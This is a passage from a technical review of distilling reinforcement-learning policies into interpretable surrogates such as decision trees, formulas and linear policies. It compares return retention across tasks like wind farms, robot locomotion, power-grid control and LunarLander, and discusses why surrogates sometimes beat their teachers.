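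The return weighting itself lowered costs by 8%, from 0.63 to 0.58, and left R² unchanged. The cost difference may be too small to trust. The middle 90% of the payments span about 30 euros, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.07 for a six-month average. Both models were tested on the same periods, so the difference between them is more certain than either average, but the paper gives no interval for it.

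The R² values are surprisingly low for surrogates that save so much. The expert-designed models are typically off by 24% of the farm's capacity, or 89 megawatts. Even LightGBM, a boosted-tree model too complex to read, reached an R² of only 0.72. If the recordings contain actions that SAC drew at random, part of the mismatch is noise that no surrogate could predict.

The task also tolerates errors. The payment depends on the net deviation over 15 minutes, so producing 20 megawatts too much in one minute and 20 too little in the next hardly changes it. Once the target exceeds what the wind can supply, raising it further makes no difference because the farm is already producing all it can. A bad minute can't stop the farm from operating, and the next period starts afresh.

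The study also tested soft decision trees, in which each split sends a state partly left and partly right. Averaging over all leaves makes the output vary smoothly, and a soft tree of depth 3 that did this reached an R² of 0.56. Using only the most probable leaf makes the tree easier to explain, but the output changes in steps again and R² fell to 0.27.

### Small trees for TD3 robots

In his bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Imitation learning from neural networks with continuous action spaces using regression trees*, Cichocki (2025) looked for the smallest tree that could replace a TD3 teacher on three MuJoCo tasks. He changed DAgger so that each round adds a fixed number of states, 5,000 by default, instead of a fixed number of episodes. With a fixed number of episodes, a bad tree would collect few new labels when it needs them most, because its episodes end quickly.

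| Task | Features | Motor commands | A fall ends the episode | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 4 | 1 | yes | 12 leaves match the teacher |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | no | 12 leaves match the teacher |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | yes | 1,000 leaves score about 3,000; the teacher scores 3,766 |

Trees with fewer than 50 leaves scored below 1,000 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The pendulum result is strong because Cichocki extended the episodes to 10,000 steps.

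Scores also fluctuated between rounds in tasks where a fall ends the episode. One pendulum tree scored a perfect 10,000, but another scored 597 a few rounds later, although the two had similar structures and similarly low training errors. Cichocki's explanation is that a good tree keeps the pole far from falling, so near-falls become rare in the data and the next tree may handle them badly. The pole then falls often, which adds the missing states to the data, and the scores recover. On Swimmer, which has no falls, the score dropped only once, after the first round. DAgger keeps the best tree from all rounds, so the drops do not harm its final result, but they show that an expert who reads two similar trees could easily approve the dangerous one.

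Ringer and Tokic ran into the same problem when they pruned trees by removing the least-used nodes, because some rarely used nodes turned out to be crucial. On continuous LunarLander, which has two engine commands, the tree with 1,024 leaves scored 236, one with 116 leaves scored 138 and one with 32 leaves scored 206. So a tree limited to 32 different actions can still land the craft well enough to pass the threshold of 200. How the tree groups states into leaves seems to matter more here than how many levels of thrust it has.

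### A four-legged robot

In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, Acero and Li (2024) trained a PPO teacher for each of four gaits of a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. They distilled each teacher into three surrogates: a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees; an explainable boosting machine; and formulas found by symbolic regression, which searches through combinations of simple operations.

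Plain DAgger produced unstable gaits, so Acero and Li had the teacher and the surrogate take turns within each episode. The teacher acted at every step at first and at every eighth step by the end. With this change, ten minutes of simulated walking per gait was enough.

| Surrogate | R² over the four gaits | Running alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting machine | 0.95–0.99 | stable, return at least equal to the teacher's |
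| Explainable boosting machine | 0.96–0.99 | stable for the whole episode |
| Formulas | 0.66–0.73 | a couple of gait cycles at most |

The formulas had a higher R² than any readable surrogate in the wind-farm study, yet they were useless on their own. They worked well if the teacher took over at least every sixth control step for walking and trotting, or every fourth for the other two gaits. When it took over less often, their return fell rapidly. The controller acts 50 times a second, so the formulas' errors became serious within about a tenth of a second.

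The boosted models succeeded, but a high R² is easier to reach than it looks, because their most important inputs were usually the previous joint commands and a gait changes little in a fiftieth of a second. The models are also hard to read as a whole, because a person would have to follow many trees, curves and heat maps for each joint. The formulas ran to as many as 90 terms and were hardly simpler. Simple controllers may still be able to walk, even though the formulas failed. *SMoSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2024) narrowed the gap to neural networks on six MuJoCo tasks with interpretable controllers trained directly on the reward.

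### Which tasks lose return

The number of motor commands is one predictor of how much of the teacher's return a tree loses. Small trees kept the teacher's return on tasks with one or two commands and lost some on Hopper, which has three. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which have six, even trees with 1,024 leaves lost about half. HalfCheetah's episodes don't end when the robot falls, so early endings cannot explain the loss there.

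Instability and falls that end the episode also matter, but their effects are hard to separate because the pendulum, Hopper and Walker2d have both. Instability makes an error grow, and if the error leads to a fall, all later reward is lost. A 12-leaf tree still succeeded on the pendulum, where it had to get only one command right. Instability and falls seem to do the most harm when a small surrogate also has to coordinate several joints.

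A low R² is therefore acceptable on a task where errors in the actions do little harm, such as the wind farm, but disastrous on a walking robot. The wind farm had an off-policy teacher, SAC, while the robot that fell over when the formulas controlled it had on-policy PPO teachers, so the teacher's training algorithm does not explain this difference in the way one might expect.

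## When the surrogate beats its teacher

Some surrogates get higher returns than the networks they copied. INTERPRETER's trees outperformed their PPO teachers on classic control, and a logistic regression reached 198.4% of its DQN teacher's return on LunarLander. This seems odd because distillation trains a surrogate to match its teacher's actions, not to maximize reward.

By the performance-difference lemma, the surrogate can outperform its teacher only if the gap V(s) − Q(s, a) is negative at some of its steps. At those steps, the surrogate takes an action worth more than the teacher's average return from that state. No such action exists if the teacher is optimal, so a real gain means that the teacher was not optimal.

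A teacher that samples its actions at random leaves a surrogate many chances to improve on it. Suppose PPO pushes right with probability 0.9 in a state where pushing right is worth 98 and pushing left 88. The state's value under PPO is then 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 88 = 97, so a tree that always pushes right gains one point over its teacher each time it reaches such a state.

A surrogate that clearly beats its teacher passes any non-inferiority test, so in that sense it has preserved performance. But it behaves differently from the teacher, which matters to anyone using it to explain the network. Its score also doesn't show how much return it would have lost compared with a better teacher.

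### Five explanations

Unfinished training leaves room to improve on the teacher, but a faithful copy of a half-trained policy is also half-trained. An unfinished teacher was not enough in Kohler and colleagues' experiments. The trees they copied from INTERPRETER's unconverged DQN teachers did badly, and the trees that beat their teachers on the same tasks had converged PPO teachers.

A surrogate can outperform a teacher that acts partly at random. *Transcendence* (2024), a paper on generative models, proves that a model trained on the answers of an expert that sometimes answers at random and otherwise correctly will outperform that expert if it sticks closely enough to the most likely answer. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls this effect skill denoising and notes that it requires uncorrelated errors. But if the PPO teacher above pushed left with a probability of 0.6, its state value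 would be 92, while a tree that always took the likelier action would get 88 because it would make the teacher's mistake every time.

How much a teacher gains from dropping its randomness depends on the task and the teacher. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) gives an upper limit on how far a policy trained with noise and run without it can fall short of the best deterministic policy, provided that small changes in the actions change the return only slightly. *Exploiting the Sign of the Advantage Function to Learn Deterministic Policies* (2019) found that running PPO deterministically did not hurt its performance on simulated robots.

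A small surrogate may also smooth out erratic choices. If a network takes a strange action in a small patch of states, a tree with few leaves can't represent the patch and uses the action of the surrounding states instead. In their 2025 benchmark, Kohler and colleagues compare this to regularisation, which restricts a model so that it generalises better. On Pong, only sufficiently simple surrogates solved the game. Ringer and Tokic similarly found that cutting branches from their Acrobot tree sometimes raised its return.

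Selecting the best of many surrogates can produce a gain in two ways. The highest measured score is partly luck, but some surrogates may also really be better than others, and choosing them by return uses the reward, which imitation alone does not. Kohler and colleagues retested the chosen surrogates on 100 new episodes in the 2025 benchmark, which removes the gain due to luck but keeps any real gain from selection.

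The last candidate is plain chance over too few episodes. Several explanations can be true at once, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Unfinished teacher | The teacher catches up when it trains longer |
| Random teacher, deterministic surrogate | The teacher catches up when it always takes its most probable action |
| Smoothing by a small model | The surrogate beats even the deterministic teacher, and larger surrogates gain less |
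| Selection of the best surrogate | The average surrogate gains less than the chosen one, and the lucky part of the gain disappears on fresh episodes |
| Chance | The gain disappears with more episodes |

### A tree that ran a power grid

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) describes a clear case of a surrogate outscoring its teacher. The study used a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 transmission lines. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, and its load can then overload other lines. The agent can reroute power away from a line by changing which equipment is connected to which busbar, a shared conductor inside a substation. It has 219 such actions and decides every five minutes. An episode ends with a grid failure or after 6,048 steps (three weeks).

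The teacher was a PPO network trained for 200,000 steps, with the calm periods skipped. During training, its entropy fell from 5.35, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 210 actions, to 1.40, equivalent to choosing evenly among about four, so the policy was still quite random. Its critic's predictions accounted for only about 15% of the variation in returns. Dmitruka and Freivalds call this teacher useful but not necessarily fully optimised.

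To collect data for the surrogates, they ran the teacher and kept only states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. For each state they recorded three actions sampled from the teacher's probabilities, so the same state could appear with conflicting labels. They then fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 much larger trees. The table shows the results over 100 held-out test episodes.

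| Controller | Mean return | Mean steps survived | Episodes that lasted three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 1,821 | 1,584 | 3 |
| PPO teacher | 4,530 | 3,884 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 5,584 | 4,728 | 59 |
| Random forest | 5,581 | 4,728 | 59 |

The tree earned 123% of its teacher's return, or 139% on a scale where taking no action scores 0. Random variation between episodes is unlikely to explain the gain. The standard deviations were 2,490 for the teacher and 2,253 for the tree, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 400 to 1,700 points for the gain. Selection is also unlikely to explain it, because both reported surrogates gained about the same amount.

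Dmitruka and Freivalds give three reasons why the surrogates beat their teacher. The partly converged teacher sometimes samples a poor action when several have similar probabilities, while the surrogates always make the same choice in the same state. The filter focused the surrogates' capacity on states where decisions matter. And trees can easily use the busbar connections, which seem to contain a simple signal about when to switch.

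The forest has 190,628 nodes and the tree has 199, yet they earned the same return, so the gain did not depend on the surrogate being small. The forest agreed with the teacher's most probable action in only 63.3% of test states, compared with 78.3% for the tree. But over 100 episodes, the total number of steps the two survived differed by two out of about 472,800, so most of their disagreements must have been harmless. In stressed states, the teacher mostly chose two of the 219 actions, and the surrogates may do better mainly because they apply these two consistently.

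This fits the randomness explanation, but the study doesn't test it directly. Dmitruka and Freivalds compared the surrogates' actions with the teacher's most probable action, but they report only one return for PPO. Their explanation implies that this teacher sampled its actions. If the same network scored about 5,584 when it always took its most probable action, the tree would have retained 100% of its return. The effect of the filter is also unknown, because both surrogates learned from filtered data.

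The paper cautions against generalising from the result. Longer training, a network designed for graphs or a different loading threshold could change the outcome, and results from one small grid are weak evidence about large ones. The tree relies mostly on busbar connections, whereas the teacher relied on line loads, so the tree may fail when a familiar configuration occurs under unfamiliar loads. In one episode, the tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The paper treats the tree as a candidate controller that still needs separate safety checks.

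### The LunarLander teacher that scored 149

Ringer and Tokic's PPO teacher for LunarLander averaged 149 with a standard deviation of 34, and its surrogate tree averaged 233 with a standard deviation of 58. They suggest that the teacher may have overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better.

Chance can't explain the 84-point gap unless each policy was tested on very few episodes. Even with ten episodes per policy, the standard error of the difference would be only 21 points. Keeping the best of ten equally good trees wouldn't explain the gap either, since luck would raise the best score by only about 28 points with ten test episodes per tree and by 9 points with 100.

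The teacher's return was low for PPO. sgoodfriend, in *PPO Agent playing LunarLander-v2*, lists three training runs that reached 269 to 282 points, and Zheng, in *PPO LunarLander-v2*, reports 249 points over 100 fresh episodes after about 760,000 training steps. PPO's return also depends on its settings. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) compared three ways of estimating advantages on this task and found that the choice affected return most under a common set of default settings. It is therefore plausible that the teacher was badly tuned or had not finished training.

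However, the teacher may have been better than its score. Ringer and Tokic label it "ppo-LunarLander-v2", which is also the name of a public network from RL Baselines3 Zoo. According to araffin's *PPO Agent playing LunarLander-v2*, that network's return is 233.56 with a standard deviation of 53.89, almost exactly the tree's result. Ringer and Tokic don't say they used this network, but three of their other teachers also share names with public networks. Those networks' scores come from *DQN Agent playing MountainCar-v0*, araffin's *SAC Agent playing MountainCarContinuous-v0* and araffin's *SAC Agent playing LunarLanderContinuous-v2*.

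| Teacher | Public score | Ringer and Tokic's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, MountainCar | −103 ± 7 | −101 ± 10 |
| SAC, MountainCarContinuous | 95 ± 1 | 94 ± 2 |
| SAC, LunarLanderContinuous | 252 ± 72 | 262 ± 64 |
| PPO, LunarLander | 234 ± 54 | 149 ± 34 |

Only the PPO lander's return is far off. If the network is the same, something about the test lowered its return, and the tree only matched what the network can do. The tree's normalised score would then be about 100%, not 124%.

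The teacher may have drawn its actions at random during the test. The standard deviation of its scores is small, so it must have lost a similar amount in most episodes. If a teacher capable of 233 points had averaged 149 because of crashes at around −100 each, it would have crashed in a quarter of its episodes, and the standard deviation would have been about 145. LunarLander awards 100 points for coming to rest, which is close to the 84-point shortfall, and a lander that reaches the pad but keeps firing its engines would lose about that much. Random actions could cause this, but so could a teacher that never learned to switch its engines off, or an erratic habit that the tree did not reproduce.

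The data therefore make chance and lucky selection unlikely, but they can't distinguish between the other three explanations. The deciding check, which takes minutes, is to run the teacher twice from the same starting states, once with random draws and once with its most probable action. A separate upload with the same title, araffin's *PPO Agent playing LunarLander-v2*, includes code for the second run, which needs only the option `deterministic=True`. If the return rises to about 233, randomness was the cause. If it stays near 149, the next steps are to train the teacher longer and distil it again, and to fit larger surrogates to the original teacher to test for smoothing.

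*Stochastic Policies Deterministic Minds* uses a more thorough version of the first check. It runs 40 PPO agents for eight Atari games with eleven evaluation policies, from fully deterministic to highly random. Applying the same procedure to a surrogate's teacher would show how much of the surrogate's gain disappears as the teacher becomes less random.

### Why teachers need similar returns

Retention above 100% often measures the teacher's weakness, and this can distort a comparison of training algorithms. Public teachers for the continuous version of LunarLander differ greatly. The SAC network averages 252 points, the PPO network in *PPO Agent playing LunarLanderContinuous-v2* averages 274, and the A2C network that araffin describes in *A2C Agent playing LunarLanderContinuous-v2* averages only 83. Suppose that a researcher distilled all three and got trees that each earned 220 points. With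 −200 as the return of a random policy, the results would be:

| Teacher | Teacher's return | Tree's return (invented) | Return ratio | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C (on-policy) | 83 | 220 | 264% | 148% |
| PPO (on-policy) | 274 | 220 | 80% | 89% |
| SAC (off-policy) | 252 | 220 | 87% | 93% |

The average return ratio would be 172% for the on-policy teachers and 87% for the off-policy one, even though the three trees are equally good. Leaving out A2C would reverse the ranking. Normalising the scores reduces the difference but doesn't remove it.

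In Ringer and Tokic's results, leaving out the LunarLander teacher would lower PPO's average retention from slightly over 100% to between 96% and 99%.

A comparison of algorithms should therefore use teachers with matching returns. The crossed design does this with copies saved during training. A copy chosen because its measured return hit the target may have hit it by luck, so its return needs to be measured again on fresh episodes. An early copy of a strong PPO teacher may also act more randomly than a fully trained weak one with the same return. If no suitable match exists, researchers can report the returns of the teacher, the surrogate and a random policy in points.

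### What the user gains

People who deploy a surrogate may not care why it beat its teacher. A grid operator choosing between the PPO network and the tree should prefer the tree, which completed 59 episodes to the network's 37, especially since engineers can inspect its 199 nodes. A study meant only to decide which controller to run doesn't need to match its teachers.

The operator could instead run the PPO network with its most probable actions. This needs no further training and might bring the same gain, although the network would still be unreadable. More training might bring a larger gain. On LunarLander, a tree that scores 233 beats a teacher at 149 but earns at least 36 points less than sgoodfriend's PPO agents. Users may accept that loss in exchange for a policy they can read, but they need to know about it to make that choice. A surrogate that beats its teacher is also a sign that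 the teacher can improve, and a tree distilled from the improved teacher may do better still.

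## Whether the loss comes from the copying or from the small policy

A surrogate that earns less than its teacher may be a bad copy, or it may already be as good as a policy of its size can be. Let J_best be the highest expected return that any policy of the chosen class can reach, where the class might be all axis-parallel trees with at most eight leaves. The total loss then splits in two:

```
J_teacher − J_surrogate  =  (J_teacher − J_best)  +  (J_best − J_surrogate)
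      total loss         =       size loss        +      copying loss
```

The size loss depends only on the teacher and the class of surrogates, so no fitting method can reduce it. Distillation causes only the copying loss, which a better method could remove without making the policy harder to read.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short road with five bends, which earns 10 points, or a long straight road, which earns 8. It earns nothing if it leaves the road. The teacher takes the short road. A tree with two leaves can't follow five bends, so the best such tree takes the long road and earns 8. A two-leaf tree fitted to the teacher's actions starts along the short road, misses a bend and earns 0. Of the 10 points lost, 2 are size loss and 8 are copying loss. More recordings of the teacher wouldn't help, because the teacher never chooses the long road, but a tree with enough leaves for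 all five bends would lose nothing.

The copying loss can't be negative, since no surrogate in the class has a return above J_best. The size loss is negative whenever the class contains a policy better than the teacher.

J_best is usually unknown, but it is at least J_direct, the score of a tree of the same size trained directly on the reward. The size loss is therefore at most J_teacher − J_direct, and the copying loss is at least J_direct − J_surrogate. If the directly trained tree scores below the copy, the comparison doesn't help estimate the copying loss, because direct training can also miss good trees.

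### Small trees with a proof of optimality

For small tasks with known rules, researchers can compute J_best exactly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) introduces OMDT, which writes the search for the best tree as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Continuous variables measure how often the policy takes each action in each state. Yes-or-no variables choose the feature and threshold of each test and the action of each leaf. The solver keeps the best tree found so far and an upper bound on the return of any tree of the allowed size. When that tree's return equals the bound, no tree of that size can do better.

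OMDT and VIPER each produced trees of depth 3, which have at most eight leaves, for the same 13 tasks. VIPER received the exact Q-values of an optimal policy, so a weak teacher can't explain its losses. Within two hours, OMDT proved that its tree was the best possible at that depth on seven of the tasks. The scores below are normalised, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the optimal one.

| Task | States | VIPER's tree | Best tree | Size loss | Copying loss |
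|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.02 |
| FrozenLake, 8×8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| FrozenLake, 4×4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.66 |

VIPER's trees lost 0.17 on average, and only 0.01 of that came from the trees' small size. Most of the copying loss comes from XOR, where the right action depends on whether two features are on the same side of a threshold. Neither feature helps on its own, so CART's greedy search finds no benefit in the first split that a good tree needs. An optimal policy for XOR fits into eight leaves, so the loss there comes from the greedy fitting rather than from imitation itself.

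FrozenLake is closer to the robot example. The agent crosses a grid with holes in it and sometimes slips sideways. On a 12×12 grid, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and OMDT's 0.68, although OMDT ran out of time before proving that its tree was the best. The optimal teacher often crosses the right-hand side of the grid. VIPER used some of its tree's leaves to copy the teacher's actions there, but the agent following that tree fell into holes on the left and never got that far.

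OMDT also ran out of time on five other tasks, and later work shows that small trees can do better on some of them than the 2023 results suggested. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) alternates between evaluating the current tree and searching for a better one, which splits one large optimisation problem into smaller ones. In a task where an administrator decides which computer in a network to restart, the 2023 scores were 0.59 for VIPER and 0.58 for OMDT, so copying seemed to lose nothing. SPOT found a tree of the same depth that scored 0.81. If both papers normalise returns in the same way, VIPER lost at least 0.22 by copying. In a game where a tiger hunts an antelope, VIPER scored −0.10, worse than random play, while SPOT scored 0.84.

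The returns of SPOT's trees are still only lower bounds on J_best, because its guarantee of finding the best tree assumes that some tree of the chosen size is an optimal policy. Some of its reported gains are also small in absolute terms. On one network protocol, Xiong and colleagues report a 506% improvement over OMDT, but both scores are below 0.003.

### Trees trained from experience

Most reinforcement learning tasks don't come with a table of transition probabilities, so the tree has to learn from episodes. Vos and Verwer (2024) introduced DTPO for this setting in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. DTPO runs the current tree for 10,000 steps and calculates how a PPO-like update would change the action probabilities at each step. It then fits a new tree to the changed probabilities and keeps it if the training objective improves. In the final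 tree, each leaf takes its most probable action.

The comparison between DTPO and VIPER, which copied a DQN teacher, covered 17 tasks. All trees had at most 16 leaves, and each average is over three training runs.

| Task | DQN | PPO | VIPER's copy of DQN | DTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe against random play | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| CartPole | 306 | 493 | 367 | 494 |
| CartPole-SwingUp | 599 | 517 | 444 | 414 |
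| Pendulum with two actions | −154 | −149 | −207 | −628 |
| FrozenLake, 12×12 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 3D navigation | 0 | 53 | 0 | 49 |

The two sources of loss are easiest to separate on tic-tac-toe. VIPER's tree scored 0.31 below its teacher, but DTPO's directly trained tree scored 0.19 higher than VIPER's, so at least 0.19 of the loss came from copying. On Pendulum and FrozenLake, direct training did much worse than copying, so DTPO's scores there can't be taken as the best a small tree can do.

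In 3D navigation, VIPER copied a DQN that never reached the goal, and the tree never reached it either. This failure came from the DQN, not from the copying or the size of the tree. DTPO tended to win on tasks where PPO beat DQN, and VIPER on tasks where DQN beat PPO. The choice between an off-policy and an on-policy algorithm can therefore greatly affect the final tree, because one may solve a task that the other doesn't.

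On the 12×12 FrozenLake, VIPER almost matched its teacher with 16 leaves but did badly with eight. On XOR, VIPER's tree scored 997 and DTPO's scored the maximum of 1,000. The two papers used different teachers and scoring, but the results fit the idea that the loss from copying shrinks once a tree is large enough to follow its teacher.

In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained trees directly with PPO and A2C. Their method, SYMPOL, runs an ordinary axis-parallel tree but calculates each update as if the tree's yes-or-no tests were smooth curves, which allows gradient training. They also trained neural networks with the same algorithms and copied them into trees with a version of DAgger. With PPO, the directly trained trees had about 50 nodes on average and the copies, limited to depth 5, had about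 60. These sizes are close enough for the comparison to give approximate bounds.

| Task | Algorithm | Network | Copied tree | Direct tree | Size loss, at most | Copying loss, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | PPO | 500 | 446 | 500 | 0 | 54 |
| CartPole | A2C | 500 | 295 | 500 | 0 | 205 |
| Acrobot | PPO | −72 | −97 | −80 | 8 | 17 |
| Acrobot | A2C | −78 | −102 | −84 | 6 | 18 |
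| Pendulum | PPO | −191 | −1,251 | −323 | 132 | 928 |
| Pendulum | A2C | −202 | −1,467 | −502 | 300 | 965 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 241 | −197 | −57 | 298 | 140 |
| LunarLander | A2C | 208 | −348 | −85 | 293 | 263 |

On Pendulum with PPO, copying accounts for at least 88% of the loss. The cause is less clear on LunarLander, because the directly trained trees also failed to land. But other small trees have landed. Ringer and Tokic's 32-leaf tree averaged 206 on the continuous version, and Engelhardt and colleagues solved the discrete version with an oblique tree that had only two levels of tests. The loss from small size is therefore probably well below 298 points, although continuous throttles and oblique tests may make landing easier for a small tree.

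Marton and colleagues say that SYMPOL causes no information loss, meaning that it deploys the same tree it trains. That tree can still get much less reward than a neural network, as it does on LunarLander.

In the two CartPole rows, both networks scored 500, but the copy of the A2C network lost almost four times as much as the copy of the PPO network. The gap widened with larger trees of depth 8, where the PPO copy scored 476 and the A2C copy 223. Marton and colleagues suggest that A2C's policies may be less settled and so harder to distil, but they say that this needs further experiments. They tuned the settings for each algorithm separately, and each average covers only five training runs with five episodes each. If the difference is real, learning on-policy can't be its cause, because both algorithms are on-policy.

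In a small grid world where the agent has to find a gap in a wall of lava, the PPO network scored 0.76, its copy 0.46 and the directly trained tree 0.95. The size loss was therefore −0.19 or lower, and the copying loss was at least 0.49. Together they make up the copy's total loss of 0.30. The tree's yes-or-no tests suit this task because the state lists which object is in which square.

### Rules and linear policies

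Direct training also works off-policy. In *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced DQN's network with a list of weighted if-then rules for each action. An action's estimated Q-value is the sum of the weights of its rules that apply. In MountainCar, for example, one rule subtracts 28.2 from the value of pushing right when the car is rolling left. Yang and colleagues compared ensembles of ten rules per action with DQN, A2C and PPO on seven tasks, averaging over ten runs.

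The rule ensembles roughly matched DQN on MountainCar (−148 for both), Blackjack and a cliff-walking task, and beat it on two of three parcel-delivery tasks. On Taxi, where the agent picks up and delivers passengers, they scored −21 and DQN scored 3. The networks were weak baselines on some tasks. On MountainCar, Ringer and Tokic's DQN teacher scored −101, and the rule ensemble's score normalised against that teacher is only 53%. Yang and colleagues didn't distil any of the networks into rules, so their experiment can't measure a copying loss.

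Even walking robots may not need a large policy. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained linear policies, which compute each motor command as a weighted sum of the robot's features. Their search shifts all the weights in a random direction and in the opposite one, runs an episode with each version, and moves the weights towards the better results. Such a policy has 102 weights on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which each have 17 features and six motor commands.

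| Robot | Linear policy, random search | SAC network, as reported in 2018 | Tree with up to 1,024 leaves, copied from SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,024 | about 11,500 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 4,205 | about 3,500 | 1,815 |

The trees in the last column are Ringer and Tokic's. The Walker2d tree earned less than half as much as the linear policy, so simplicity alone does not explain its loss. Either trees with a fixed action in each leaf suit this robot badly, or the copying failed to find a good tree. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different versions of the tasks and the 2018 figures are the best averages reached during training. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, also warns that high scores on these robots may come more from exploiting the simulator's approximations than from walking sensibly.

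### How small a surrogate can be

How small a tree can be and still keep the return depends heavily on the task. Vos and Verwer (2024) varied the number of leaves and kept the best of six training runs at each size. Four leaves were enough for near-optimal play on CartPole, eight on the 4×4 FrozenLake and 16 on Pendulum with two actions. CartPole-SwingUp needed 64 or 128 (both numbers appear in the paper).

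Researchers can find the limit by training a new tree for each size or by cutting back a large one. Ringer and Tokic take the second approach. They run the tree, count how often the agent passes through each node, and remove a batch of the least-used nodes. They then measure the smaller tree's return. If it is too low, they split the batch in half and try each half separately, until they have isolated the nodes the tree needs to keep its return.

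Their rule for accepting a smaller tree is

```
required return = min( max(R_previous − Δ, floor), R_start − Δ )
```

Here Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step, and the floor is the lowest return allowed at any stage. Suppose the original tree scores 236, Δ is 12 and the floor is 118. If a tree scores 230, the next one must score at least 218. If a tree scores 260 by luck, the next one would have to score at least 248, which is more than the original tree scores, so the last term lowers the requirement to 224. If a tree scores 125, the floor applies and the next one must score at least 118. A series of small accepted losses can therefore halve the return.

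The trace for continuous LunarLander shows how permissive the settings were. The table gives some of the accepted trees.

| Leaves | Average return | Standard deviation | Share of teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236 | 96 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219 | 126 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 164 | 150 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 138 | 164 | 52.4% |
| 33 | 194 | 119 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 206 | 91 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168 | 157 | 63.9% |

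Going from 32 leaves to 31 lowered the return by 38 points, so under the rule above Δ must have been at least 16% of the original tree's return. The floor must have allowed a loss of at least 42%. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix is even looser, because the return only has to reach the lower of the floor and R_previous − Δ, so it could keep falling below the floor.

### Why 32 leaves beat 116

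Retention fell to 52.4% at 116 leaves and then recovered to 78.4% at 32, a difference of 69 points in score. Part of that difference comes from comparing a low point with a high point. The five listed trees with 116 to 126 leaves averaged 148, and the five with 29 to 33 leaves averaged 187, a difference of 39 points.

Most of the remaining 39-point difference is probably real, though this depends on the number of test episodes. The standard error of the difference would be about 29 points with ten episodes per tree and about 9 with 100. The scatter among neighbouring trees suggests the larger number, because the averages within each group of five have a standard deviation of only 11 to 14 points. Noise alone would produce 41 to 49 points with ten episodes and 13 to 16 with 100. (If all the trees faced the same starting states, their averages would scatter less, and this comparison would overestimate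 the number of episodes.)

The loss can't come from the tree's size, however. Adding tests whose branches all lead to the same action can turn a 32-leaf tree into a 116-leaf tree that makes the same decisions, so the best tree with 116 leaves is at least as good as the best with 32. The pruning produced some bad trees before it reached better ones, possibly because it removes branches in pieces. If one part of a branch tilts the lander and another part straightens it again, removing only the second part could do more harm than removing both.

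A single pruned tree is thus poor evidence of how well a tree of its size can perform. Judging by the 116-leaf tree alone, one would conclude that a readable tree loses half the return. Unless the 32-leaf tree's score was lucky, it shows that limiting a tree to 32 leaves causes a loss of at most about 57 points, or 22% of the teacher's return.

### What a person has to read

The 2025 benchmark by Kohler and colleagues measures readability by computing time, which corresponds to the task of working out a single decision, and program size, which corresponds to reading the whole policy. Every surrogate had to be written as plain Python because, in the usual software libraries, overhead made policies of the same type take almost the same time whatever their size.

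The number of features in the state was the best predictor of both measures for the best surrogates. Fairly simple surrogates solved Pong (20 features) and HalfCheetah (17), but no surrogate solved Seaquest (180). The threshold for solving HalfCheetah was only 3,000 points, about a third of what Ringer and Tokic's SAC teacher earned. The best compromise between return and readability was a small neural network on LunarLander and a tree on Pong.

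A tree with 1,024 leaves is fast to run but large. If it is balanced, each decision takes ten comparisons, against five for a tree with 32 leaves. But the whole tree has 1,023 tests, and printing it with one line for each test and leaf would fill about 40 pages, compared with little more than one for the smaller tree. For continuous LunarLander, the large tree also stores about 4,100 numbers (a feature and a threshold for each test, and two engine settings for each leaf), nearly as many as the 4,610 weights of a small CartPole network.

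A solver can still check such a tree, and an engineer can trace a single decision after an accident. But a tree of this size that keeps 90% of the return is a weak result for anyone who has to understand the policy before approving it. Vos and Verwer say that even their CartPole-SwingUp tree, which they limited to 32 leaves, may be too large to interpret completely, although they could explain parts of it.

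Marton and colleagues trained a small tree to cross a grid where the goal and the lava were always in the same places. The tree solved the task every time, but reading it showed that the agent had only learned to follow the wall and avoid the lava, and that it ignored the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it with random positions, the agent reached the goal.
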